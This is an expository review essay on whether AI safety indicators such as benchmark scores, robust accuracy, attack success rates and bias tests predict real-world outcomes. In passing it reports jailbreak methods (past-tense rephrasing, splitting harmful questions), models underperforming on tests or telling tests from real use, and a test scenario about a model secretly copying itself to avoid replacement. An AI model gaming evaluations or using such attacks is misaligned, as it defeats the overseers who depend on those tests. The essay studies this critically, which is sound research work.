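# Have intermediate indicators of alignment progress predicted outcomes that mattered?

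## What an intermediate indicator is and what counts as predicting

An intermediate indicator is a quantity that people measure now because they expect it to predict an outcome that is expensive, slow or dangerous to observe. In AI safety, the outcome usually concerns what happens after a model is released, such as how often it misbehaves with real users or whether anyone is harmed. Developers have to decide whether to release the model before they can observe this, so they rely on test scores. Researchers also rely on test scores to judge whether work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is making progress.

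### Why researchers rely on stand-ins

Some outcomes are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. OpenAI estimates failure rates by replaying past user conversations with a model it has not yet released. According to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has just under a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test of one million, but would occur about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion. To find such rare failures, OpenAI uses separate, targeted tests, including red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model break its rules.

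*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that waits for proof leaves people exposed in the meantime, while one that acts early may adopt a measure that does not work. The review also points out that some tests would be hazardous. To find out directly whether a model can help with a weapon, evaluators might have to prompt it to do part of the work.

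Safety researchers most often track benchmark scores, probe accuracies and red-team pass rates. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model gives an acceptable answer, and it is a proxy for how the model will behave in ordinary use. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect a property such as deception. Its accuracy on prepared examples is a proxy for how well it would detect that property in real conversations. A red-team pass rate is the share of deliberate attacks that a model withstands. If 3 attacks in 100 succeed, the pass rate is 97 per cent and the attack success rate is 3 per cent. Either number is a proxy for how well the model will withstand real attackers.

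### Four meanings of "it predicted"

People who write that an indicator predicted an outcome may be making any of four claims:

- It ranked systems correctly: the models with better scores also had better outcomes.
- It got the direction of change right: when the score improved from one version to the next, so did the outcome.
- It got the level right: a forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 conversations met a reality of about 20.
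- It still held in a new setting, with other users, other data or another kind of model.

An indicator that predicts levels correctly also gets rankings and directions right, but it is possible to get both of those right and the levels wrong. Suppose a safety test gives four models scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the models then behave acceptably in 50, 55, 60 and 65 per cent of difficult real conversations. The scores rank the models perfectly but are poor forecasts of the level, being 10 points too high for the weakest model and 25 too high for the strongest.

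Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, ignores errors of that sort. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the pairs of values lie along a straight line. In the example they lie exactly on one, so the correlation is 1 even though every level is wrong. If the real-use figures were instead 50, 51, 52 and 90, the order would be the same, but the pairs would no longer lie on a straight line and the correlation would fall to 0.80.

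Rank correlation, also a number from −1 to 1, measures how similarly two measures order the same items. The common version, Spearman's, uses each value's rank instead of the value itself, so for 50, 51, 52 and 90 it is still 1. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the top two of the four models swap places in real use, each is off by one rank, and the correlation drops to 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

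A high correlation can also be easy to achieve, because very bad models are easy to tell from very good ones. Developers more often need to compare a new model with the last one, and the two may differ only slightly. For this comparison, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses a previous-rate baseline, which forecasts that the next model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. Suppose the last model misbehaved in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and a new test forecasts 30 for its successor. If the true figure is 22, the test predicted the direction correctly but missed the level by 8, while the baseline missed it by only 2. If the true figure is 60, the test was off by a factor of two and the baseline by a factor of three. An indicator worth using should beat this baseline, which requires no further testing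 once the last model's rate is known. OpenAI's simulated deployments beat it in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour.

### Predictive validity and Goodhart's law

Predictive validity is the degree to which an indicator's values predict the outcome in cases that weren't used to choose the indicator. The last condition matters because an indicator can fit known cases by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a test unrelated to safety has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the true ranking. A team that tries 24 such tests has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly, and only fresh cases or another method of validation can show that the fit was luck.

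Psychologists have long faced a similar requirement. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) note that a questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way. They doubt that many AI safety tests would meet this standard. In a typical test of the kind they criticise, a researcher might tell a language model in a few sentences that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and then ask whether it would. An AI agent, meaning a language model inside software that lets it use tools and act, would meet the same situation very differently. In their illustration, the agent's input mixes lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions the replacement among other news, and nobody asks it what it would do. They argue that because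 the inputs and available actions differ, answers to the short version are unlikely to represent what the agent does. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and the matter still open.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link to the goal once people or training optimise for it. A teacher who drills last year's exam questions raises marks more than knowledge. An indicator may therefore have good predictive validity when it is proposed and much less after several years as a target. Machine learning has an unusually well-documented test case, because thousands of researchers spent a decade trying to raise a single number.

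### ImageNet accuracy as a worked example

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the web, sorted into categories such as animals, vehicles and household objects. Researchers tried to raise top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which a model's first guess at the category is right. This score was meant to indicate how well a model recognises images in general. The test photographs stayed the same for years, and researchers routinely adjusted their models based on how the models scored on them.

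Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which the original dataset also used, picked out the images that showed the right object, and the team selected 10,000 of those. They then ran published models spanning a decade on both the original and new test sets.

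All of the models did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83 to 72 per cent. The order, however, barely moved: AlexNet, the 2012 network that made the method popular, went from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent and stayed in 64th place, and the much later ResNet-152 went from 78.3 to 67.0 and stayed in 21st. A straight line describes the whole set well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

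For ResNet-152 the line gives 66.7, within half a point of the truth.

To find out why accuracy fell, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. The first is chance variation in sampling the new pictures, which is about one point either way with 10,000 images. The second is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which years of tuning had inflated scores on the old pictures specifically. Goodhart's law would take this form on a test set. The rest is the distribution gap, a real difference in difficulty between the old pictures and the new.

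Later models gained more on the new pictures than on the old, since the slope of the line is above 1. If tuning were the main cause, they should have gained less, because they had been through more rounds of it. Small choices about which correct pictures to include had large effects. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images that nearly all the workers had picked, average accuracy was 2 points above the original level, and when they matched the workers' original rate of agreement, it was 12 points below. They could not exclude the possibility that tuning lowered every model's accuracy on the new pictures equally. But the damaging version of Goodhart's law, in which scores rise without any improvement in the underlying ability, did not happen here.

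On the four claims, ImageNet accuracy ranked models almost perfectly, though the order changed at the very top, where the models in first and fourth place, at 82.9 and 82.5 per cent, both scored 72.2 on the new set. It got the direction of change right wherever the change was more than slight, but it was badly off on the level of accuracy. The new set hardly tests prediction in a new setting, because it is a careful copy of the old test.

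Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data that differed in some known way. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line in the other accounts for, and they stretched the accuracy scale near 0 and 100 per cent, which brings the relationship closer to a straight line. Between ImageNet and the rebuilt test set, R² was 0.996 across 219 models. For satellite images it was 0.984, although the models had trained on pictures taken between 2002 and 2013 and were tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, it was 0.881 among models that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among the others.

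There are exceptions. In one task, models had to find tumour tissue in microscope slides. The training slides came from some hospitals and the test slides from another, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent at the new one, so the new hospital could not have used the familiar score to choose among them. The linear relationship was also weak when random noise was added to small photographs, with an R² of 0.44.

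Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of when the line should appear. It has two classes of data points, each scattered around its own centre, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The change of setting scales the distance between the centres by a factor α and the scatter by a factor γ, and it also pushes the centres in some random direction. If the classifier was built without knowledge of that direction, and the data have many dimensions, then very nearly

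Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. Take α = 0.7 and γ = 1. A classifier with 97.7 per cent accuracy sits at position 2, moves to 1.4 and ends at about 92 per cent. One with 84.1 per cent sits at 1, moves to 0.7 and ends at about 76. Both lose accuracy and neither overtakes the other.

In the same model, the linear relationship between old and new accuracy can break down in two ways. The first is noise whose pattern does not match the natural variation in the data. When the team gave the grainy noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The second is an opponent who knows the classifiers and picks the direction of the change, in which case old accuracy may be a very poor predictor of new accuracy. This is a problem for safety, where part of the worry is about people who study an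 AI model in order to break it.

In later theoretical work, *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to turn the correlation negative, so that the model with the better score on familiar data does worse on changed data. Choosing a model by the indicator is then worse than choosing at random, which is the worst case for the ranking claim.

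The rebuilt test set and the changed data both kept the original task. In practice, people retrain a model that did well on ImageNet for a task of their own. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) checked whether the ImageNet score helps people choose which model to retrain. They retrained 19 models on six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes, covering animals in camera-trap photos, diabetic eye disease, proteins in microscope images, skin cancer, cassava leaf diseases, and land use in satellite images. The following results, in per cent correct, are for five of the models on three of these tasks.

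| Model and year | ImageNet | Camera traps | Cassava leaves | Land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 63.59 | 82.58 | 97.93 |
| VGG-13 (2014) | 71.6 | 75.06 | 88.99 | 98.85 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 76.1 | 73.96 | 87.75 | 99.19 |
| EfficientNet B4 (2019) | 83.4 | 73.49 | 88.36 | 98.70 |
| ConvNext-tiny (2022) | 82.5 | 78.51 | 88.89 | 99.11 |

AlexNet is last everywhere, as expected from its ImageNet score, but the score helps little in predicting how the other models rank. EfficientNet B4 scores almost 12 points higher than VGG-13 on ImageNet but does worse on four of the six practical datasets, including all three in the table. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation with ImageNet ranged from 0.30 for eye disease to 0.77 for skin cancer. Among models above 70 per cent on ImageNet, the only ones a practitioner would now consider, the ordinary correlation was between 0.05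 and 0.44.

Part of that fall is expected, because any correlation tends to shrink when the weak models are removed from the sample. On the satellite task, most models also scored above 99 per cent, which left hardly any room to improve. The eye-disease task did have room. Fang and colleagues got better results there from extra training data and altered copies of the training images than from a newer model, and the winners of the public competition on the same data did better still. A higher ImageNet score was therefore a poor guide to progress on that task.

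They also found that a model's average result on the other five practical datasets predicted its camera-trap accuracy better than its ImageNet result did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.58. For cassava leaves, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.52. The average had no such advantage for skin cancer or land use, but the findings suggest that an indicator predicts an outcome better when it resembles that outcome.

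Fang and colleagues' results are consistent with the near-perfect lines that Miller and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compared each model's accuracy before and after a change of data, keeping the task the same and not retraining, whereas Fang and colleagues changed the task and retrained. The ImageNet studies strongly support the ranking claim for close copies of the test and for some changes of data. For practical tasks, they support it only when the models are far apart in quality. None of them supports the claim about levels. Fang and colleagues leave open whether the field has over-optimised for ImageNet, but their results fit a milder form of Goodhart's law, in which a benchmark keeps measuring the same thing while that thing becomes a smaller part of what people need.

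### Whether tests before release predict real-world risk

In the most authoritative assessment of today's general-purpose AI models, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": performance on tests run before a model's release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They give several reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they name, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Models can also underperform in tests, and it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use. No set of tests covers every way a model can fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

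The strongest evidence in the review comes from an experiment on language models that received extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks therefore failed to rank the models by reliability, and ranking is the least demanding of the four claims. In a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks, because a model can be safer than its rivals and still make dangerous mistakes, but it is evidence against assuming that a high-scoring model is safe.

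The verdict covers usefulness as well as risk, gives no figure for the strength of the link, and rests on work published before December 2025. "Not reliably" also leaves open the possibility that particular tests do predict. Events since then have hardly weakened the verdict. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. They emerged during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

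To judge a particular indicator, one has to ask four questions: what did people measure, what did it stand for, what was the outcome, and how did people compare the two? For the practical datasets, the answers are ImageNet accuracy, general skill at recognising images, accuracy on six tasks after retraining, and correlation across 19 models. The question about the outcome needs the most care. Accuracy on a set of eye photographs is closer to what a clinic wants than ImageNet accuracy, but it is still a test score, and none of the ImageNet studies tracked what happened to patients. In safety research, too, the "outcome" is often just a more realistic test, and a good match with it shows only that the indicator predicts another proxy.

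## Robust accuracy on altered images and attack success rates for chatbots

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an opponent has altered each one, within a small fixed limit, to cause a mistake. The new ImageNet pictures, by contrast, were not chosen to make models fail. Researchers have worked on robust accuracy for about a decade, an unusually long record for a safety indicator. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the attack success rate.

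### How robust accuracy works

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a leading classifier labelled correctly with 88 per cent confidence. The same classifier labelled it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence after the photograph was changed too slightly for people to notice.

The most studied version of the problem uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The opponent may change all of them, but none by more than 8, or about 3 per cent of the range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of pictures that the classifier gets right under every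 change within the limit:

robust accuracy = share of pictures x for which f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label and δ is the change. The opponent knows everything about the classifier. A picture counts as a failure if even one change makes the classifier mislabel it.

As Carlini says, nobody is really going to alter a picture of a cat so that a classifier labels it guacamole. Researchers studied such attacks because they are a small, measurable case of a system that does well in ordinary use but fails when someone looks for its weaknesses. Resisting small changes is necessary for security but far from sufficient, since a real attacker need not keep the changes small. Carlini adds that if a determined opponent cannot make a system fail, it will not fail by accident either.

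*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that all current machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attacks and that this causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals. Some of those proposals use one model to check another's work, and the model being checked could learn to exploit the checker's vulnerabilities.

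### Why published scores were too high

Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run a program that searches for a harmful change to each picture and count the pictures for which it finds none. This gives an upper bound, because the search can miss harmful changes. If a classifier withstands every allowed change to 50 pictures in 100, and the search finds a harmful change for only 30 of the other 50, the reported score is 70 per cent when the true figure is 50. A better search can only lower the reported score. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure.

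A high score can therefore come from a weak test rather than a strong defence. Most search programs need a signal from the classifier about which changes are pushing it towards a mistake, and some defences disrupted that signal without removing the mistakes. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that later testing exposed flaws in most newly proposed defences that had no mathematical guarantee. The testers often used standard methods that already existed when the defence came out, so many of the original scores were too high when they were published.

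Carlini gives an example from a paper at a leading computer security conference. The paper's classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 92 per cent, but when he ran the paper's own attack on part of the data, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. That should have been a warning, because an attack is supposed to lower a classifier's accuracy. He changed one character in the test code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

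Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to prevent this. They test each model with AutoAttack, a set of four search programs that run in sequence, each working on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and it lowered the published scores of almost all the models they examined. They also exclude three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat standard searches without being more robust: those that give the search no usable signal, those that answer partly at random, and those that run an optimisation of their own before answering. These rules may exclude some good designs, which Croce and colleagues accept in return for reliable scores.

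Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. One early model scored 18.50 per cent on it and 7.40 per cent after a more persistent search. More recently, MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent, which would have been the record, but RobustBench ranks it second because a test tailored to its design lowered its score to 73.10 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the higher figure as the top result.

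### The best score since 2020

In October 2020 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.87 per cent, according to an old copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website. Carlini's talk includes a plot of the scores available in 2020. Progress looked roughly linear then, and extending the trend gave about 90 per cent within four years. The best score reached 71.07 per cent in 2023 and 73.71 per cent in 2024, and the 2024 model was still in first place in April 2026.

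Paid forecasters were also too optimistic. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best results on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025 (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The first year's results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| Specialised knowledge | 57.1 | 67.5 |
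| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Robust accuracy was the only one of the four measures to fall short of its forecast. The miss was modest and within the range that forecasters had thought plausible, and the best score passed the forecast level of 70.4 per cent in 2023. But a forecast of no change after October 2020 would have missed by 0.7 points, compared with the forecasters' 3.8. In his review of the second year, Steinhardt scored only the mathematics and knowledge questions. By then the best mathematics result was 69.6 per cent.

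A score of 100 per cent is probably out of reach. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the 73.71 per cent model, includes a small study of the 2,629 test pictures that the model got wrong under attack. Human volunteers and GPT-4 labelled the original and altered versions, and their accuracy was on average 25 per cent lower on the altered ones. The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid. Robust accuracy is calculated as if a change within the limit never affects the correct label, which seems to be untrue for these pictures. Leaving them out would raise the model's score to about 79 per cent.

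The team estimated that people average about 90 per cent accuracy, close to the ceiling they had separately predicted from how scores rise with more computing and better data. By that estimate, the best model is about 17 points behind people, a smaller gap than its shortfall from a perfect score. The estimate also qualifies Carlini's remark that any five-year-old could solve the problem.

### What the score tracked

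Croce and colleagues list several uses for robust models outside security. Earlier work had applied them to transfer learning (retraining a model for a new task) and to interpretability, because their internal features tend to match human perception more closely. Croce and colleagues say that higher robust accuracy could improve many of these applications, which is a weaker claim than a finding that models higher on the leaderboard do better at them. Their analysis also found that robust models are markedly underconfident, which makes the probabilities they attach to their answers less reliable.

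Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, so anyone who deploys one should expect more errors even without an attack. Bunzel compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with classifiers trained without any defence. The robust models averaged 87.49 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures, 12 points below the best undefended classifier and about 7.6 below undefended ones of the same or similar design. The ten most robust averaged 93.65 per cent, so a high robustness score doesn't necessarily mean unusually low accuracy on ordinary pictures.

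Safety researchers had hoped that this work would help to secure more powerful systems, and language models are a test of that hope. Chatbots don't appear on the image leaderboard, so nobody can compute a correlation between its scores and their security, but we can ask whether the methods carried over. The main way to raise robust accuracy is to train a classifier on altered pictures, which works because the 8/255 limit defines exactly which alterations count. Text has no comparable limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that developers instead train language models against known attacks, which gives no assurance about other attacks.

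### Whether the field has made progress

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argue that the move to language models has made a hard problem worse. After a decade of research, defending against small changes to images remains a largely unsolved problem, even though the goal was clear and anyone could check a result. With language models, researchers disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, and an attacker may write anything. Automated searches for attacks also work poorly on text, and in early 2025 people still found worse failures by hand. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". In 2026 the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, though in the abstract they still write only that the work "may be failing".

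Rando and colleagues also anticipate objections. One is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always going to be harder. Another is that refusing is easier than classifying, because an image model has to label each picture correctly, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the request. They answer that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, or break a harmful question into harmless-looking parts.

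The most direct objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true of average performance, but they think the worst case has barely improved. A skilled attacker can still get harmful answers from a model that resists most attempts. However, their point about measurement also weakens their own case, because if nobody can test defences reliably, nobody can show that progress is absent. The 2026 title is stronger than the argument supports.

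Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis but are more hopeful. They blame the slow progress on images largely on researchers pursuing better benchmark numbers without rigorous testing, a case of Goodhart's law, and think language model research can avoid repeating the mistake. They propose narrower questions, such as testing one type of harm at a time, along with open models and shared leaderboards. Rando and colleagues recommend much the same for scientific work, and cite the limit on image changes as a good example of a well-defined problem. Both teams therefore see lasting value in the testing methods image researchers developed.

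Some of those testing habits are hard to transfer to language models. Schwinn and colleagues describe a simple check from the image work, in which testers remove the limit on how much an attacker can change the picture. Every defence should then fail, because the attacker can replace the picture with a different one. If a defence still scores well, something is wrong with the test. This check doesn't work for language models, because even an automated attack with no limits may fail where a patient person would succeed. In his talk, Carlini allows that text might be easier to defend, because it gives an attacker fewer possible inputs than an image does. He says he could find out within two days whether an image defence works, and that he doubts anyone can do this for a language model.

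### Attack success rates for language models

To compute an attack success rate, researchers apply an attack method to a set of requests that a model should refuse. The rate is the share of requests for which a grader decides that the reply breaks the rules. As with robust accuracy, the result depends on how hard the testers try, so it is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Rates reported as low have often turned out higher under stronger testing.

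The sets of requests are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the common ones hold 100 to 500 requests and that some papers use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 58 per cent. By the same method, the interval for 3 successes in 100 runs from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, so two models with reported rates of 3 and 6 per cent may have the same true rate. These intervals apply to real attacks only if attackers make requests like those in the test, and the usual sets consist mainly of short, repetitive requests in English.

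It is also disputable whether a model should refuse some of the requests. Beyer and colleagues mention questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and Schwinn and colleagues mention tests that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. If a developer has chosen to allow either, the test records a successful attack on a model that is behaving as intended.

Errors by the graders also distort attack success rates. Early studies searched replies for particular phrases, and most now use another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues note that many such graders count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. An attack can also fool both the model and the grader, which makes the rate too low. In the extreme case, a developer could build the same grader into the defence and block every reply it flags, so the measured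 rate would be zero even if the grader missed harmful replies. A model that refuses every request would also score zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how useful the model remains.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker's effort. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a tester who tries each request once will report a rate of about 1 per cent, while one who tries each request a hundred times and counts any success will report about 63 per cent. Beyer and colleagues found that papers do not compare attacks at consistent levels of effort. Even with the same attack on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, small choices about formatting, numerical precision and which characters to allow moved the rate between 71 and 85 per cent, and a careful researcher might have made any of them. Without the standing instructions that normally precede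 a conversation, the rate was 47 per cent.

A ranking of models compiled from different papers may therefore reflect differences between the testers more than differences between the models. Comparing one company's model over time is no easier, because developers often update their systems without announcing it and block specific attacks soon after researchers publish them. When a published attack stops working, the model may have become more secure in general, or the developer may have blocked only that attack, and repeating the old test cannot show which.

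## Bias benchmarks and bias in actual use

Research on social bias allows a more direct comparison than the work on image robustness and chatbot attacks, because researchers have measured both an indicator and something closer to the outcome on the same models. The outcome is unequal treatment, such as when a system makes more mistakes about women or passes over qualified applicants from one group. The indicators are mostly quick tests of a model's associations, such as whether it links nurses with women.

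### The word-embedding association test

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, which is a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A program learns the vectors from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

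The word-embedding association test, or WEAT, turns these similarities into a bias score. It needs two sets of target words, such as stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs, and two sets of attribute words, such as "he, him" and "she, her". Each job t gets an association

s(t) = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words

and the score is the sum of s over the male jobs minus the sum over the female jobs.

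Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with he = (1, 0), she = (0, 1), physician = (0.8, 0.6) and secretary = (0.6, 0.8). All four have length 1, so multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine of any two. Physician has a cosine of 0.8 with "he" and 0.6 with "she", so s, the difference, is 0.2. For secretary, s is −0.2, and the bias score is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Turning both job vectors to point halfway between "he" and "she" would bring the score to 0. In practice, researchers also divide by the spread of s across the jobs to make scores from different word lists comparable.

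WEAT's inventors wanted to show that embeddings reproduce human results on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Other researchers later used the score to judge whether they had removed bias from embeddings, assuming that a lower score would mean less bias in the applications built on those embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021). They call measures of the embeddings intrinsic and measures of an application's behaviour extrinsic.

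### From embeddings to applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and built two kinds of application on them. One identified whom a pronoun refers to in English sentences. For example, in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician. A biased system identifies the physician less reliably when "he" is replaced with "she". The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The team measured bias as the gap between groups in precision (the share of a system's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

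The researchers needed embeddings with many different levels of bias, so they used two methods to lower and raise it. The first was to remove sentences from the training text. Removing some that fit a stereotype lowered the bias, and removing some that contradicted one raised it. The second was to move the trained vectors of chosen word pairs closer together or further apart. After each change, the researchers measured WEAT and the application's bias again.

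Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the tasks that held for all tasks, languages and algorithms. In the pronoun task, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias when the embeddings came from word2vec, but no significant correlation when they came from fastText. For English hate speech there was no overall relationship, but for recall the correlation was moderately positive among embeddings altered after training and moderately negative among those altered before it. In Spanish, neither bias against women nor bias against migrants rose with the WEAT score overall, though there were fewer data points.

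The paper's title is slightly too strong, given the word2vec exception. But someone who had lowered a WEAT score could not tell from it whether the application had become fairer or less fair.

### From single words to longer text

Language models have since replaced these embeddings in most applications, and many standard bias tests now look at a model's choice of one word or a short answer. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether such tests predict bias in longer text. Their standard test gives a model a job title followed by "is", as in "nurse is", and adds up the probabilities that the next word is male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). It covers 20 jobs held mostly by men and 20 held mostly by women, and yields three scores:

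- Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the male and female probabilities, whichever is larger.
- Skew is the average of the male probability minus the female one, so a positive value means that the model leans male overall.
- Stereotype is the average of the probability that fits the stereotype minus the one that contradicts it.

A model that made every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman would have the worst possible neutrality and stereotype scores but a skew of 0.

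The team then computed the same scores for three kinds of text that people ask chatbots to write: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, user personas (product designers' sketches of imaginary customers), and short paragraphs for people learning English. It calls these tests RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". Each model wrote at least 30 texts per job and task, and the team classified each text as male or female by its pronouns. For the seven models with both kinds of score, the rank correlations between the standard test and the longer texts were as follows.

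| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In none of the nine comparisons was the least biased model on the standard test also the least biased in the longer texts. A random pick would be right one time in seven, and nine independent picks would all miss about a quarter of the time, so the standard test did no better than chance, though it was not clearly worse.

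With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a useful link in some of these pairs. The ranking by skew is also odd because Lum and colleagues count the lowest value as the least biased even when it is negative, so a model that made every character female would rank first.

The longer tests hardly predicted one another either. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. If bias in stories is unrelated to bias in personas, no single score can predict both very well, however realistic it is. Lum and colleagues therefore warn teachers not to rely on the language-exercise test alone when choosing a model. They did not study how any of these texts affected readers.

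*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) compared eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of use and also found that bias in one area did not reliably predict bias in another. One dataset was BBQ, a popular benchmark of questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In the published scores, BBQ ranks the models much as the hiring test does, with a rank correlation of about 0.83, but its correlation with a legal task is about −0.70. The three small Llama models had the worst scores on BBQ and the best on the legal task.

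### From associations and scores to decisions

A model may reproduce a stereotype when tested for it but not when making decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite, to test this in eight recent models. When the models divided 100 points among possible educational backgrounds, seven gave high-status backgrounds significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones, by margins of 7 to 62 points. The same models then scored applicants with identical records but different surnames for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. The surname made almost no difference to the scores in most models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had associated elite surnames with high-status backgrounds most strongly.

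Across the eight models, the correlation between association bias and decision bias was 0.20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship remains very uncertain. There was also little decision bias to predict. The experiment gives better evidence about the size of each bias, since very strong association bias accompanied a negligible effect on decisions.

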